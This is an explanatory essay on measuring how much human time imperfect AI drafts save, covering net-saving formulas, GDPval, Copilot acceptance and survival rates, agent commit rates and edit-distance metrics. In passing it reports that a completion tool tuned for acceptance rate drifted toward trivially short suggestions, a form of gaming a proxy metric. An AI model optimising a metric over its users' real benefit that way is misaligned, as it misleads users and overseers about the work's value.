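# Measuring the value of imperfect AI drafts by the human effort needed to fix them

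## What an AI draft costs and what it can save

People who use AI systems at work mostly get drafts, which are outputs they may use, repair or discard. A draft might be a line of code, a change to a program, a proof, a data analysis or a few pages of text. Developers usually compare AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and many benchmarks score each answer as a pass or a fail. On a programming benchmark, for example, a script tests the code and records whether it passes every test. These scores are easy to compute and repeat, but they are a poor guide to how much work a draft saves the person who asked for it.

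Suppose a programmer needs 80 minutes to make a change by hand. With an AI system, the programmer spends 15 minutes describing the change and reading the result. In one case, the new code fails a test because it writes dates in the wrong format, and the programmer fixes it in 10 minutes. The job takes 25 minutes in total. In another case, the code passes every test, so a pass/fail score ranks it above the first draft. But it repeats logic that exists elsewhere in the project, and the programmer needs two hours to untangle it before colleagues will accept it. That job takes 135 minutes, 55 more than making the change by hand.

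Both sums depend on the required standard, which is the set of stated conditions that a piece of work must meet to count as finished. Passing the tests is often only one of these conditions, and code that passes them frequently still needs repair to meet the rest.

### The path of a draft

A person requests a draft, reviews it, and accepts or discards it. An accepted draft usually needs some repair before the person or their group adopts it, and someone may change it again later. These steps are easiest to track in software, because developers already record most of them. A developer who wants to change a shared project opens a *pull request*, a set of proposed code changes that other people read, comment on and sometimes send back. Once the reviewers are satisfied, someone *merges* the pull request, which makes the changes part of the project's main code.

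| Step | Human time | What researchers can measure there |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Instructing time | Time spent writing instructions |
| Review | Review time | Time spent reading and checking |
| Acceptance or discard | Little beyond the review | Acceptance rate: the share of suggestions shown to users that they insert into their work |
| Repair | Fix-up time | Fix-up time itself, or edit distance: the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the final version |
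| Adoption | Colleagues' review time | Time to merge: elapsed time from opening a pull request to merging it |
| Later change | Rework | Retention: the share of adopted material still unchanged after a stated period |

A saving is the difference between the working time a task takes with the draft and without it. No entry in the right-hand column measures that difference. Acceptance rate, edit distance and retention are not measured in minutes, and time to merge includes the nights and weekends the pull request spends waiting.

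### Net saving

The value of an AI draft is its *net saving*, which is the time the work would have taken without the draft minus all the time people spend because of it. A first estimate needs five quantities.

- *Baseline time*, B, is the working time the same person would need to reach the required standard without the draft. Nobody can observe it on a task that the person did with AI, so researchers have to estimate it.
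- *Instructing time*, D, goes into describing the task to the AI system.
- *Review time*, R, goes into reading and checking the draft, even if the person then throws it away.
- *Fix-up time*, F, is the hands-on time that brings a draft to the required standard once the person has found its faults.
- The last quantity, q, is the chance that a draft is worth repairing. A draft that needs no repair belongs here too, with F = 0.

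Assume for now that a discarded draft leaves the whole task still to do. Every attempt costs D + R. With probability q the person then spends F, and otherwise the full B, so the expected time with AI is

D + R + qF + (1 − q)B.

Subtracting this from B gives

**expected net saving = q(B − F) − (D + R).**

Suppose B = 80 minutes, F = 20 minutes and D + R = 15 minutes. If 60% of drafts are worth repairing (q = 0.6), the user saves an average of 0.6 × 60 − 15 = 21 minutes per task. The saving falls to zero when q equals (D + R)/(B − F), which is 15/60, or 25%, in this example. Below that rate, the user loses time on average. Cutting instruction and review from 15 minutes to 5 saves as much time here as raising q from 60% to about 77%.

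Once the review is over, the time in D and R has already passed, so a draft is worth repairing whenever F is less than B. Repairing a draft that needs 70 minutes of fixes is ten minutes faster than starting again, but the whole job then takes 85 minutes, longer than if the programmer had never asked for a draft. q and F both depend on which drafts the user chooses to repair. A user who keeps only nearly perfect drafts will have a low q and a low F, and a more patient user will have higher values of both, so neither number means much without the other. If the drafts people keep come mostly from short tasks, B in the formula must be the baseline time for those tasks, which is lower than the average over all tasks.

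Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derived a break-even of the same form for GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types. They divide the expected time spent checking a suggestion, plus any waiting time, by the time saved when the programmer edits an accepted suggestion instead of writing the code after rejecting it. If the probability of acceptance is below that ratio, the tool should not show the suggestion. But most of these terms were hard to estimate. Their best predictor of checking time, built from Copilot's usage logs, explained only 13% of the variance and was hardly better than always guessing the median. They judged editing and writing time even harder to predict, so they relied on the probability of acceptance, the one term they could predict well. The logged checking times are also suspect, because programmers sometimes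 insert a suggestion first and think about it afterwards. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), an earlier paper from the same group, includes a correction for this.

### Salvage and later rework

The assumption that a discarded draft is worth nothing is usually too harsh. A programmer may throw away the code and keep the idea, or a test, or the name of a library function. Let S be the baseline time that a discarded draft still saves. S can be negative, if the draft sends its reader down a wrong path. In the other direction, let L be the extra rework that an adopted draft causes later, beyond what the person's own work would have caused. Then

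**expected net saving = q(B − F − L) + (1 − q)S − (D + R).**

With S = 10 and L = 15 in the example above, the saving drops from 21 minutes to 16. Salvage alone would raise the saving from 21 minutes to 25, and rework alone would cut it to 12.

L is the term that studies most easily miss, because it arises after timing ends and often affects someone else. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes two analysts who receive the same AI-written brief, a page of company figures that takes 90 minutes to produce by hand. One checks it against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other thinks it looks good and finishes in six minutes, leaving both errors in place. If only time is measured, the second analyst appears to do better by 28 minutes.

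If a study measures both time and errors, we can calculate how long an error must take to fix before it cancels out the time saved. Lijo does this for an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task chosen to lie just beyond what GPT-4 did well. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got the right answer 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but produced about 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so GPT-4 saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes, which seems unlikely for advice to a client.

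So there is a tradeoff between R and L, and a user can always shorten the review by finding fewer errors. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that could look up any of the nine figures in a brief. In one condition, the reviewer's instructions gave the true share of faulty briefs, 30%, and none of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the share as 3% instead, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Under the time values set in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes later. The experiment can't show how far people behave in the same way.

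### GDPval's try-then-fix model

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office work in 44 occupations. Experienced professionals built its tasks from their own jobs, and other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, then asked how much time an expert would save by trying a model first and, if the result was unsatisfactory, doing the task personally. For one try, their expected time is

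M + R + (1 − w)H.

M is the time the model takes, R is the expert's review time, H is the expert's time to do the task alone, and w is the *win rate*, the share of cases in which graders rated the model's work better than the human's. Across the 220 tasks analysed, H averaged 404 minutes by the experts' own reports. R averaged 109 minutes and was taken from the time graders spent on a first comparison. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%. The expected time, M + R + (1 − w)H, is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, and the speedup is 404/360 = 1.12×.

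| Model | Win rate | Model time only | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

The "model time only" column leaves out the human's work. A claim that models did these tasks about a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts used the same kind of count. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) pointed out that the claim covered only the model's running time and billing rates. When review is included, a GPT-5 user saves 44 minutes on a task of nearly seven hours, and a GPT-4o user loses time. The last column is for an expert who keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough.

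GDPval's model is the net-saving formula with q = w and no instructing time, fix-up time or salvage. A draft either wins and needs no further work, or loses and the expert starts again from scratch. The model's break-even win rate is (4.5 + 109)/404, about 28%, which o4-mini barely exceeds.

Treating every losing draft as an empty page is hard to reconcile with the paper's own evidence. Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts to rate the GPT-5 drafts that had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in another 23% the new expert preferred the GPT-5 draft. The most common verdict, at roughly 48%, was that the draft was acceptable but weaker than the human version. A second expert therefore found about seven in ten of the losing drafts usable, yet the calculation assumes that each takes the full 404 minutes to redo. If repairing those usable drafts took a quarter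 of the baseline time, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the rest needed a full redo, the speedup would be about 1.8× and the saving 175 minutes instead of 44.

Nobody measured the real fix-up time, so Lijo gives bounds. The speedup is 1.12× if every rejected draft needs a complete redo and 3.56× if every one needs only trivial repair. Review time limits the upper end. An expert who spends 109 minutes checking each draft cannot get a speedup much above 404/109, or 3.7×, even with a perfect and instant model.

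Other simplifications make the AI look more useful than it is. The tasks came with full written instructions, which take someone time to write in ordinary work, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened them. A draft can be better than a human's version and still contain faults that need fixing. Win rates also fell as tasks got longer, so longer tasks need redoing more often, and multiplying an average failure rate by an average task length underestimates the time spent redoing work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't account for the damage from catastrophic mistakes. They also note a bias against the AI, since an expert who tries again will usually write a better prompt and review faster.

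Models have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of GDPval comparisons. The 2025 formula counts only wins, so this figure can't be used in it directly. If a tie is good enough to use, and model and review times have not changed, the speedup is about 2.3×. As fewer drafts need redoing, review makes up more of the remaining time, and further gains have to come from shortening it.

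It is unclear how quickly review time falls as drafts improve. In a theoretical model by Lijo, where a fault takes five minutes to find on average, a sensible worker checks for about 11.5 minutes less each time the share of faulty drafts falls tenfold, whether from 10% to 1% or from 1% to 0.1%. This holds only if errors are serious enough for checking to remain worthwhile throughout.

### Working time and elapsed time

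GDPval's formula adds the model's minutes to the expert's, as if the expert waited while the model worked. This makes little difference when the model takes 4.5 minutes. But coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps on their own, can run for much longer, and their users do something else in the meantime. If an agent works for 40 minutes and its user spends 15 on instructions and review, 55 minutes have passed but the user has worked for only 15. Waiting time should be included only when the person actually waits, which is how Mozannar and colleagues treat it.

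The distinction is awkward to apply in practice. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, began an experiment in August 2025 in which developers timed their own tasks with and without AI. Some said they could not easily tell how long a task had taken because they had worked on an unrelated one while the agent ran. Such multitasking is no longer rare. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found in usage data from OpenAI's coding agent Codex that more than 10% of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

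### Time saved and value produced

A person who saves an hour may spend it on something worth less than an hour of their old work. In a May 2026 note, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, at one hour each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, and now writes four documents and eight pull requests. The old day's output would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's output would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between the two, as long as the engineer divides the day sensibly. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, the gain is 41%.

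Adding up B − F over everything a person does with AI gives something close to the higher figure, because the total includes tasks the person would never have done by hand, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". For example, a dashboard that would have taken three days to build by hand has a large baseline time, but if nobody would have built it, using AI may not have saved anyone any time.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the gain in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. These are beliefs, and developers in an earlier METR experiment overestimated their time savings by 40 percentage points. An analysis of seven METR employees' sessions with a coding agent estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks where they used it. METR (2026)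 treats this range as a soft upper limit on their real gain.

Counts of merged code have the same problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) points out that this does not mean eight times as much research gets done, since coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa still estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR dispute this estimate.

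## Acceptance rates: how often people take the suggestion

Acceptance rate is the easiest of these measures to collect, because the code editor automatically logs each acceptance or rejection with a time stamp. A completion tool such as Copilot shows its suggestion as grey text at the cursor, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to reject it.

### What the editor logs

Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at GitHub, which makes Copilot, describe Copilot's log in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022). The log begins with an *opportunity*, a moment when the software's rules allow a suggestion, for example because the cursor is not in the middle of a word. At most opportunities, Copilot shows nothing. When a programmer accepts a suggestion, the software checks the file after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds. The suggestion counts as "unchanged" if it is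 still there exactly as accepted, and as "mostly unchanged" if its edit distance is under 33%, so a 100-character suggestion still qualifies after someone has inserted, deleted or replaced 32 characters.

These are the averages per user over four weeks in early 2022:

| Event | Count | Share of shown | Share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 13,085 | – | – |
| Shown | 1,872 | 100% | – |
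| Accepted | 504 | 27% | 100% |
| Mostly unchanged after 30 seconds | 434 | 23% | 86% |
| Mostly unchanged after 600 seconds | 382 | 20% | 76% |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds | 329 | 18% | 65% |
| Unchanged after 600 seconds | 241 | 13% | 48% |

In GitHub's data, people accepted 27% of the suggestions shown, which is the usual acceptance rate. Dividing by opportunities instead gives about 4%. The survival rate also depends on the definition. After ten minutes, 48% of accepted suggestions were unchanged and 76% were mostly unchanged. According to TraeAI's summary of a more recent report from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, the share of accepted AI code still present after 60 minutes rose from about 76% at the start of 2026 to about 81%. We can't compare that with either of GitHub's survival figures without knowing how Cursor treats small edits.

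The denominator of an acceptance rate matters most when a tool hides some of its suggestions. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 66,329 logged interactions at a large technology company to predict, before a suggestion appeared, whether a programmer would accept it. Their model was right 92% of the time on balanced data, and its most important inputs included the editor's version and the programmer's past acceptance rate. A company could use such a model to hide suggestions that people would probably reject. Suppose people accept 300 of 1,000 suggestions, and a filter then hides 500, including 50 of the 300. The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 50%, while the number of accepted suggestions falls by a sixth. The filter may well save time, because nobody has to read the 450 hidden suggestions that would have been rejected,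 but we can't tell from the higher rate whether it does.

Devin's *The Golden Metrics* recommends measuring characters per opportunity instead of acceptance rate, because this measure falls when a filter hides useful code. It combines the share of suggestions that reach the screen, the share that people accept and the length of each accepted suggestion. Copilot scored about two characters per opportunity in the GitHub data.

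### Suggestions, lines and all code

An acceptance rate per suggestion counts a single line the same as a whole function. In *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo*, Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues (2025) reported rates per suggestion and per line for a business-data company with about 400 developers. Over 26 days in late 2024, developers accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of suggested lines. The average acceptance therefore added roughly 40% fewer lines than the average suggestion contained. Developers may have preferred short suggestions, or taken only part of long ones, which the 33% counts as full acceptances. The choice of unit also affects comparisons between editors. Developers accepted similar shares of suggestions in VS Code and in JetBrains editors, but the line rate was about 50% higher in VS Code, for reasons Bakal and colleagues don't know.

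Acceptance rates don't measure the share of a company's code that came from AI. *Agentic Much?* (2026) cites figures showing that programmers at Meta accepted 22% of suggestions from CodeCompose, a code completion tool, and that these made up 8% of the company's code.

### The survey behind the metric

Zoominfo chose acceptance rate because GitHub recommended it, and GitHub's recommendation is based on a survey. Ziegler and colleagues emailed 17,420 users of Copilot's free preview and matched 2,047 responses to usage logs. Respondents rated their agreement with 12 statements, some about speed, such as completing tasks faster, and others about frustration, fulfilment or learning from the suggestions. Each respondent's score for perceived productivity was the average of their answers.

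Acceptance rate correlated with this score at 0.24, more strongly than any other measure in the logs. The correlation is still weak and accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores.

The researchers had expected survival to be informative, since a programmer who accepts a bad suggestion wastes time reading it and then more time deleting it. But every survival measure did worse than plain acceptance:

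| Correlation with perceived productivity | 30 s | 120 s | 300 s | 600 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly unchanged, per suggestion shown | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Unchanged, per suggestion shown | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Mostly unchanged, per suggestion accepted | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Unchanged, per suggestion accepted | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The top two rows stay near 0.24 largely because they contain the acceptance rate, since a suggestion can survive only if someone accepted it. The bottom two rows remove that effect and show almost no connection between whether accepted code survived for ten minutes and how productive its user felt. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a rough template can be worth more than a perfect but obvious line. This fits the net-saving formula, in which a suggestion that replaces 60 seconds of work and needs 20 seconds of fixing saves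 more time than a flawless one that replaces five seconds of typing.

However, this study did not measure working time. People can think they are working faster when they aren't, as the developers in METR's study did. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge this and cite an earlier experiment in which programmers liked Copilot but did not finish tasks measurably sooner.

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared acceptance rates with task times. They gave 243 programmers, mostly students, 35 minutes of short coding tasks, either without AI or with one of several models. People without AI averaged 400 seconds per task. Those with GPT-3.5 accepted 15% of its completions and were 78 seconds faster. Users of CodeLlama-7b, a small model, accepted 9% but were 10 seconds slower than people without AI. Users of the larger CodeLlama-34b accepted 5%, the lowest rate, yet were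 64 seconds faster. The times also include people who used a chat version of each model.

The gap between 5% and 9% and the 64-second saving could both be due to chance, so this experiment does not establish that the less popular model was better. It gives some support to survival as a measure of time saved, because over the first minute people kept accepted code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the order of the time savings. Three models are too few to settle this, but GitHub's survey is not evidence against survival, because its questions were about something else.

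### Why people accept and reject

Programmers often accept a suggestion so they can inspect it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, 21 programmers completed tasks with Copilot, then watched recordings of their sessions and labelled what they had been doing. Checking suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity, while writing new functionality took 14%.

Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion before checking it, because accepted code appears in colour, which makes it easier to read, or because Copilot sometimes offered one line at a time when the lines made sense only together. When they planned to check later, they accepted 98% of the suggestions they saw. They then edited 53% of those they accepted, compared with 18% of the ones they had checked before accepting.

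Accepting suggestions before checking them distorts two terms in the net-saving formula, because it inflates the apparent share of useful drafts and hides review time. In the log, suggestions accepted this way were on screen for an average of 3.25 seconds. Including the checking that came afterwards raised the average to 15.21 seconds. Programmers who checked first sometimes checked again after accepting, which raised their average from about four seconds to seven.

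A programmer may also accept a suggestion and delete it moments later, and the acceptance still counts. The opposite error happens when someone rejects a suggestion but uses something they learned from it, such as the name of a library function, to write their own version. The log contains a rejection, although the suggestion had some salvage value.

Short, obvious suggestions can also raise the rate. Ziegler and colleagues point out that splitting each suggestion in half and offering the halves in turn would probably turn one acceptance into two, with little benefit to the user. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but later realised that this could favour large numbers of simple, short suggestions. It now also tracks how many accepted characters people keep. Rewarding length also has risks.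 During training, an early version of GitHub's new model produced overlong completions with too many comments.

Acceptance also varies with the person and the setting. American Copilot users accepted 23.5% of suggestions at weekends and 21.2% during weekday working hours, but Ziegler and colleagues traced most of the difference to who was working. People who normally coded only on weekdays accepted fewer suggestions when they worked at a weekend. In *The RealHumanEval*, programmers were 3 to 10 times as likely to accept a suggestion they had requested as one that appeared automatically. At the company that Jiang and colleagues studied, accepted suggestions came disproportionately from older versions of the editor, even though newer versions generally came with newer models. If a manager ranks teams or models by acceptance rate, the ranking may reflect these differences instead.

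### When an agent makes the whole change

Coding agents edit files directly, so users may never explicitly accept a suggestion. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* says that Copilot's agent has no "suggest then accept" flow. Its sample log contains 345 agent events, 2,342 added lines and no acceptances. If a company's programmers accept 300 of 1,000 ordinary completions, adding those 345 events to the denominator lowers the acceptance rate from 30% to 22%, even though nobody has rejected any more code.

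Other logging rules are just as arbitrary. GitHub counts a click on the Copy button in chat as an acceptance but doesn't count copying the same text with Ctrl+C. Copilot's command-line tool always recorded zero suggested lines until a change announced in July in GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026).

For agents, a better measure is how much of their code reaches a commit, where a developer saves a set of changes to the project's history. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. It found that 59.4% of the code agents wrote reached a commit. The largest loss, about 30%, was code that users decided not to commit. Agents also overwrote some of their own work, often after the user objected. Excluding those overwritten lines, users kept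 65.4% of the code.

In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, users committed 65.0% of the agent's lines, compared with 55.9% in sessions where both contributed code. Baumann and colleagues warn that the higher share may reflect less scrutiny. Despite the higher acceptance rate, vibe coding took a median of 10.7 minutes of session time per 100 committed lines, against 5.5 minutes for shared work, and its code introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line. Session time is not the same as the user's working time, so these figures don't measure net savings.

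An acceptance rate per session also leaves out help that doesn't produce committed code. In a quarter of the sessions, people wrote all the committed code themselves and used the agent for other work, such as explaining existing code or debugging. The acceptance rate in those sessions was zero, whether or not the agent saved them time.

Measuring acceptance per conversation instead of per pull request can reverse a comparison. In June 2026, about a third of one-turn conversations with Cursor's cloud agents led to a pull request, and 67% of those pull requests merged. Among conversations of 12 or more turns, over four in five led to a pull request, and 59% of those merged. Short conversations therefore have a higher merge rate per pull request, but long ones are more likely to end in a merge, at about 47% against 22%. Long conversations also take more of the user's time for instructing and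 reviewing, and people may persist longest with the changes they most want.

A merge doesn't prove that anyone examined the code, either. Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, which tracks agents on public GitHub, found that 91.5% of Claude Code's pull requests merged. But in projects that belonged to organisations or had at least ten stars, only a third of its merged pull requests had a human reviewer other than the author. Across all agents, 44.3% of a sample of 230 merged pull requests from these projects had no such reviewer. The person who ran the agent may have read the code without leaving a review, but the public record wouldn't show that.

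### Equal acceptance, opposite savings

Suppose two completion tools both have an acceptance rate of 30%. Tool A suggests short lines that take two seconds to check, while Tool B suggests longer blocks that take ten. Neither tool needs instructions to make suggestions, and we ignore salvage and later rework.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 100 |
| Suggestions accepted | 30 | 30 |
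| Review time per suggestion shown | 2 s | 10 s |
| Baseline time per accepted suggestion | 15 s | 40 s |
| Fix-up time per accepted suggestion | 3 s | 15 s |
| Total net saving | 160 s | −250 s |

Tool A saves 12 seconds on each of 30 acceptances, or 360 seconds in total, and its users spend 200 seconds reviewing suggestions. Tool B saves 25 seconds per acceptance, or 750 seconds in total, but its users spend 1,000 seconds reviewing. Tool A breaks even at an acceptance rate of about 17% and Tool B at 40%, so at 30% only Tool A saves time overall. Counting accepted characters instead would probably rank Tool B higher, even though it loses time, because its suggestions are longer.

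### What to log and how to use the rate

A log that supports more than a bare percentage should include:

- every opportunity, whether the tool showed a suggestion, and whether the user had asked for one;
- the suggestion's length, how much of it the user accepted, and which action counted as acceptance;
- the accepted text at fixed intervals afterwards, with the rule for calling it unchanged;
- the user's language, editor and model versions, and any change in the logging rules;
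- for agents, the purpose of the session, the lines written and committed, and whether a person read them.

Time on screen is not enough to measure review, so a study needs at least a sample of sessions in which people label or time their checking, both before and after they accept a suggestion.

Acceptance rate is useful for testing small changes to one tool. A developer can randomly give some users a new model while keeping the display rules and the length of suggestions the same. Ziegler and colleagues recommend the rate for such incremental comparisons but advise against using it as the only measure of quality. A sudden fall can also be a sign of a fault, such as suggestions in the wrong programming language. Developers can use the predicted chance of acceptance to help decide when to show a suggestion, as in Mozannar and Bansal's break-even rule. GitHub's *About Copilot usage metrics*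 goes further and tells managers that a high rate indicates relevant and useful suggestions. To convert that rate into minutes saved, managers would still need the baseline, review and fix-up times for the suggestions their staff accept.

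## Edit distance: how much of the draft people change

Acceptance rate counts an accepted draft the same whether it needs one new word or a complete rewrite. Edit distance differs between the two cases, and a program can compute it from the draft and the final version without anyone timing the work.

### Counting the changes

Levenshtein distance, the most common kind, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Fang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MindCopilot*, describe a draft that gives the temperature of an experiment as 273 K when the right figure is 298 K. To find the distance between the two numbers, a program fills in a grid, with the draft down the side and the correction along the top:

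| | start | 2 | 9 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **start** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **2** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **7** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **3** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The cell in row i and column j holds the distance between the first i characters of the draft and the first j characters of the final version:

D(i, j) = min[D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c]

The three terms stand for deleting a character, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one. Keeping a character adds nothing to the distance (c = 0), and replacing it adds 1. The bottom-right cell holds the edit distance, 2. Researchers usually divide the distance by the length of the text, so in a 74-character sentence the ratio for this correction is 2/74, or about 3%. The 33% limit for "mostly unchanged" code in Copilot's logs is also such a ratio.

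Translation researchers count words instead. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) defines translation edit rate as the number of edits that turn a machine translation into a human reference translation, divided by the average length of the references in words. An edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one word, or moves a whole phrase. In the paper's example, a machine translation puts "this week" in a different place, writes "the Saudis" for "Saudi Arabia" (two substitutions) and leaves out "American". It needs four edits to match a 13-word reference, a rate of 31%, although it is fluent and means almost the same thing.

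The rate is high because the reference is only one of many good translations. So Snover and colleagues also defined a human-targeted edit rate, for which an editor corrects the machine's output and the corrected version becomes the reference. On 100 Arabic sentences, each translated by two systems, this lowered the average rate from 49.6% to 33.5%.

The human-targeted rate suits AI drafts because the user's final version is already a corrected draft. If an editor replaces seven words, inserts two, deletes two and moves one phrase, and the final text has 100 words, the rate is 12/100, or 0.12. Snover and colleagues divided by the length of the independent translations so that nobody could improve a score by padding the correction. Most AI drafts have no independent version, so we have to divide by the length of the final text instead.

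Snover and colleagues also coached their editors to make as few changes as possible, which ordinary users have no reason to do. Even with coaching, the editors' average edit rates ranged from 30% to 36%.

### What happens between the two versions

Edit distance compares only the first and last versions, so it misses anything a person tried and then undid. A programmer might type a 200-character workaround, delete it one character at a time, and then fix the bug by adding a single character. A keystroke log would record 401 keystrokes, but the edit distance is 1. If someone instead pastes in a 200-character paragraph with a keyboard shortcut, the edit distance is 200, but the log records only the few keys in the shortcut.

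Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, tracked the intermediate edits to 5,831 accepted code completions from 1,141 developers. An editor extension saved a developer's file after every one-second pause, and the researchers kept snapshots at least ten seconds apart. The median history had four snapshots and lasted 50 minutes, including time spent on other work.

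The user may not have typed all of the changes. A developer can change hundreds of characters by telling the AI system, in one sentence, to redo a function. Liang and colleagues cite a study of about 1,000 Google developers who, after accepting an AI edit, changed the code by hand 62% of the time and prompted the tool again 12% of the time. A log should therefore record whether the user or the AI system made each change.

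### Time, edits and mental effort

Research on post-editing, the correction of machine translations by people, has long treated the amount of editing and the time it takes as different things. The distinction comes from Krings and Koby's *Repairing Texts* (2001), the English edition of a German study by Hans Krings. As O'Brien (2004), in *Machine Translatability and Post-Editing Effort*, explains, Krings divided effort into three kinds:

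- *temporal effort*, the time a correction takes;
- *technical effort*, the insertions, deletions and moves;
- *cognitive effort*, the thinking needed to find a fault and decide what to do about it.

Edit distance measures technical effort, but net saving depends on temporal effort. Cognitive effort is the main reason the two differ, and it is the hardest of the three to observe. Krings asked translators to think aloud, but this slowed them down by almost a third. O'Brien instead used a program to log every keystroke and pause, and treated pauses as a sign of thinking.

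O'Brien also used Krings's measure of relative effort, which divides the time to correct a machine translation by the time to translate the same sentence from scratch. Of the first 40 sentences of a software manual, eight took longer to correct than to translate, and most of the others took at least 60% as long. In the net-saving formula, this ratio is roughly (R + F)/B.

### Tests against editing time

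In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021), better machine translations needed less editing but did not reliably take less time to edit. Fifteen professionals put English documents into Czech, starting from the output of one of 13 systems, a human translation, or no draft at all. The weakest system's output needed the most editing but took 5.1 seconds per word to correct. Output from one of the strongest systems needed much less editing but took 8.0 seconds per word, longer than the 6.0 seconds for translating from scratch. Only one editor handled each system's version of a document, so differences in editors' speed may explain part of this result.

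Later studies of text from language models found a clearer link. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, had Claude 3 Sonnet answer 200 French accounting questions. Four accounting experts each corrected every answer with a reliable expert text beside them, which produced 800 timed edits. Timing began when the expert received the answer, so the times include reading.

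Devatine and Abraham proposed a distance that borrows a method from file compression. The method cuts a text into phrases, each the longest stretch that has already appeared earlier. Their distance is

d(S → T) = LZ(S | T) − LZ(S),

where S is the draft, T is the final version, S | T is one followed by the other, and LZ counts the phrases. A long passage that someone moves or copies adds only about one phrase, however many characters it has. Devatine and Abraham computed each distance twice, once from the draft alone and once from the draft with the expert text attached, so that passages copied from the expert text would count as repeats.

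Fang and colleagues tried a different approach. Their knowledge-aware distance uses a language model to give each edit a cost, with a higher cost for correcting a fact than for changing a phrase. They tested it on timed writing sessions from the CoAuthor dataset of 2022, in which people revised AI suggestions. These are the correlations with editing time in the two studies:

| Measure | Accounting, draft alone | Accounting, with expert text | CoAuthor sessions |
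|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Compression distance | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Translation edit rate | 0.42 | 0.28 | – |
| Knowledge-aware distance | – | – | 0.69 |
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning) | −0.63 | −0.56 | −0.47 |

BERTScore's correlation with editing time is negative because more similar texts take less time to edit. Compression distance clearly beats Levenshtein distance only when it includes the text the accountants were copying from. It had no advantage in the CoAuthor sessions or on a set of translations edited in a tool that did not support moving blocks of text. Knowledge-aware distance did best in its only test, but even a correlation of 0.69 accounts for less than half of the variation in editing time.

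More detail about the types of edits doesn't necessarily make predictions of editing time much better. In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) timed eight professional editors on about 17,000 sentences, some of which a grammar tool had already corrected. The researchers then predicted the time for each sentence from its length and its edits. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.56 when they used only broad categories of edits and 0.57 when they used 24 specific types. The predictions were off by 16 to 19 seconds on average, for sentences that took about half a minute.

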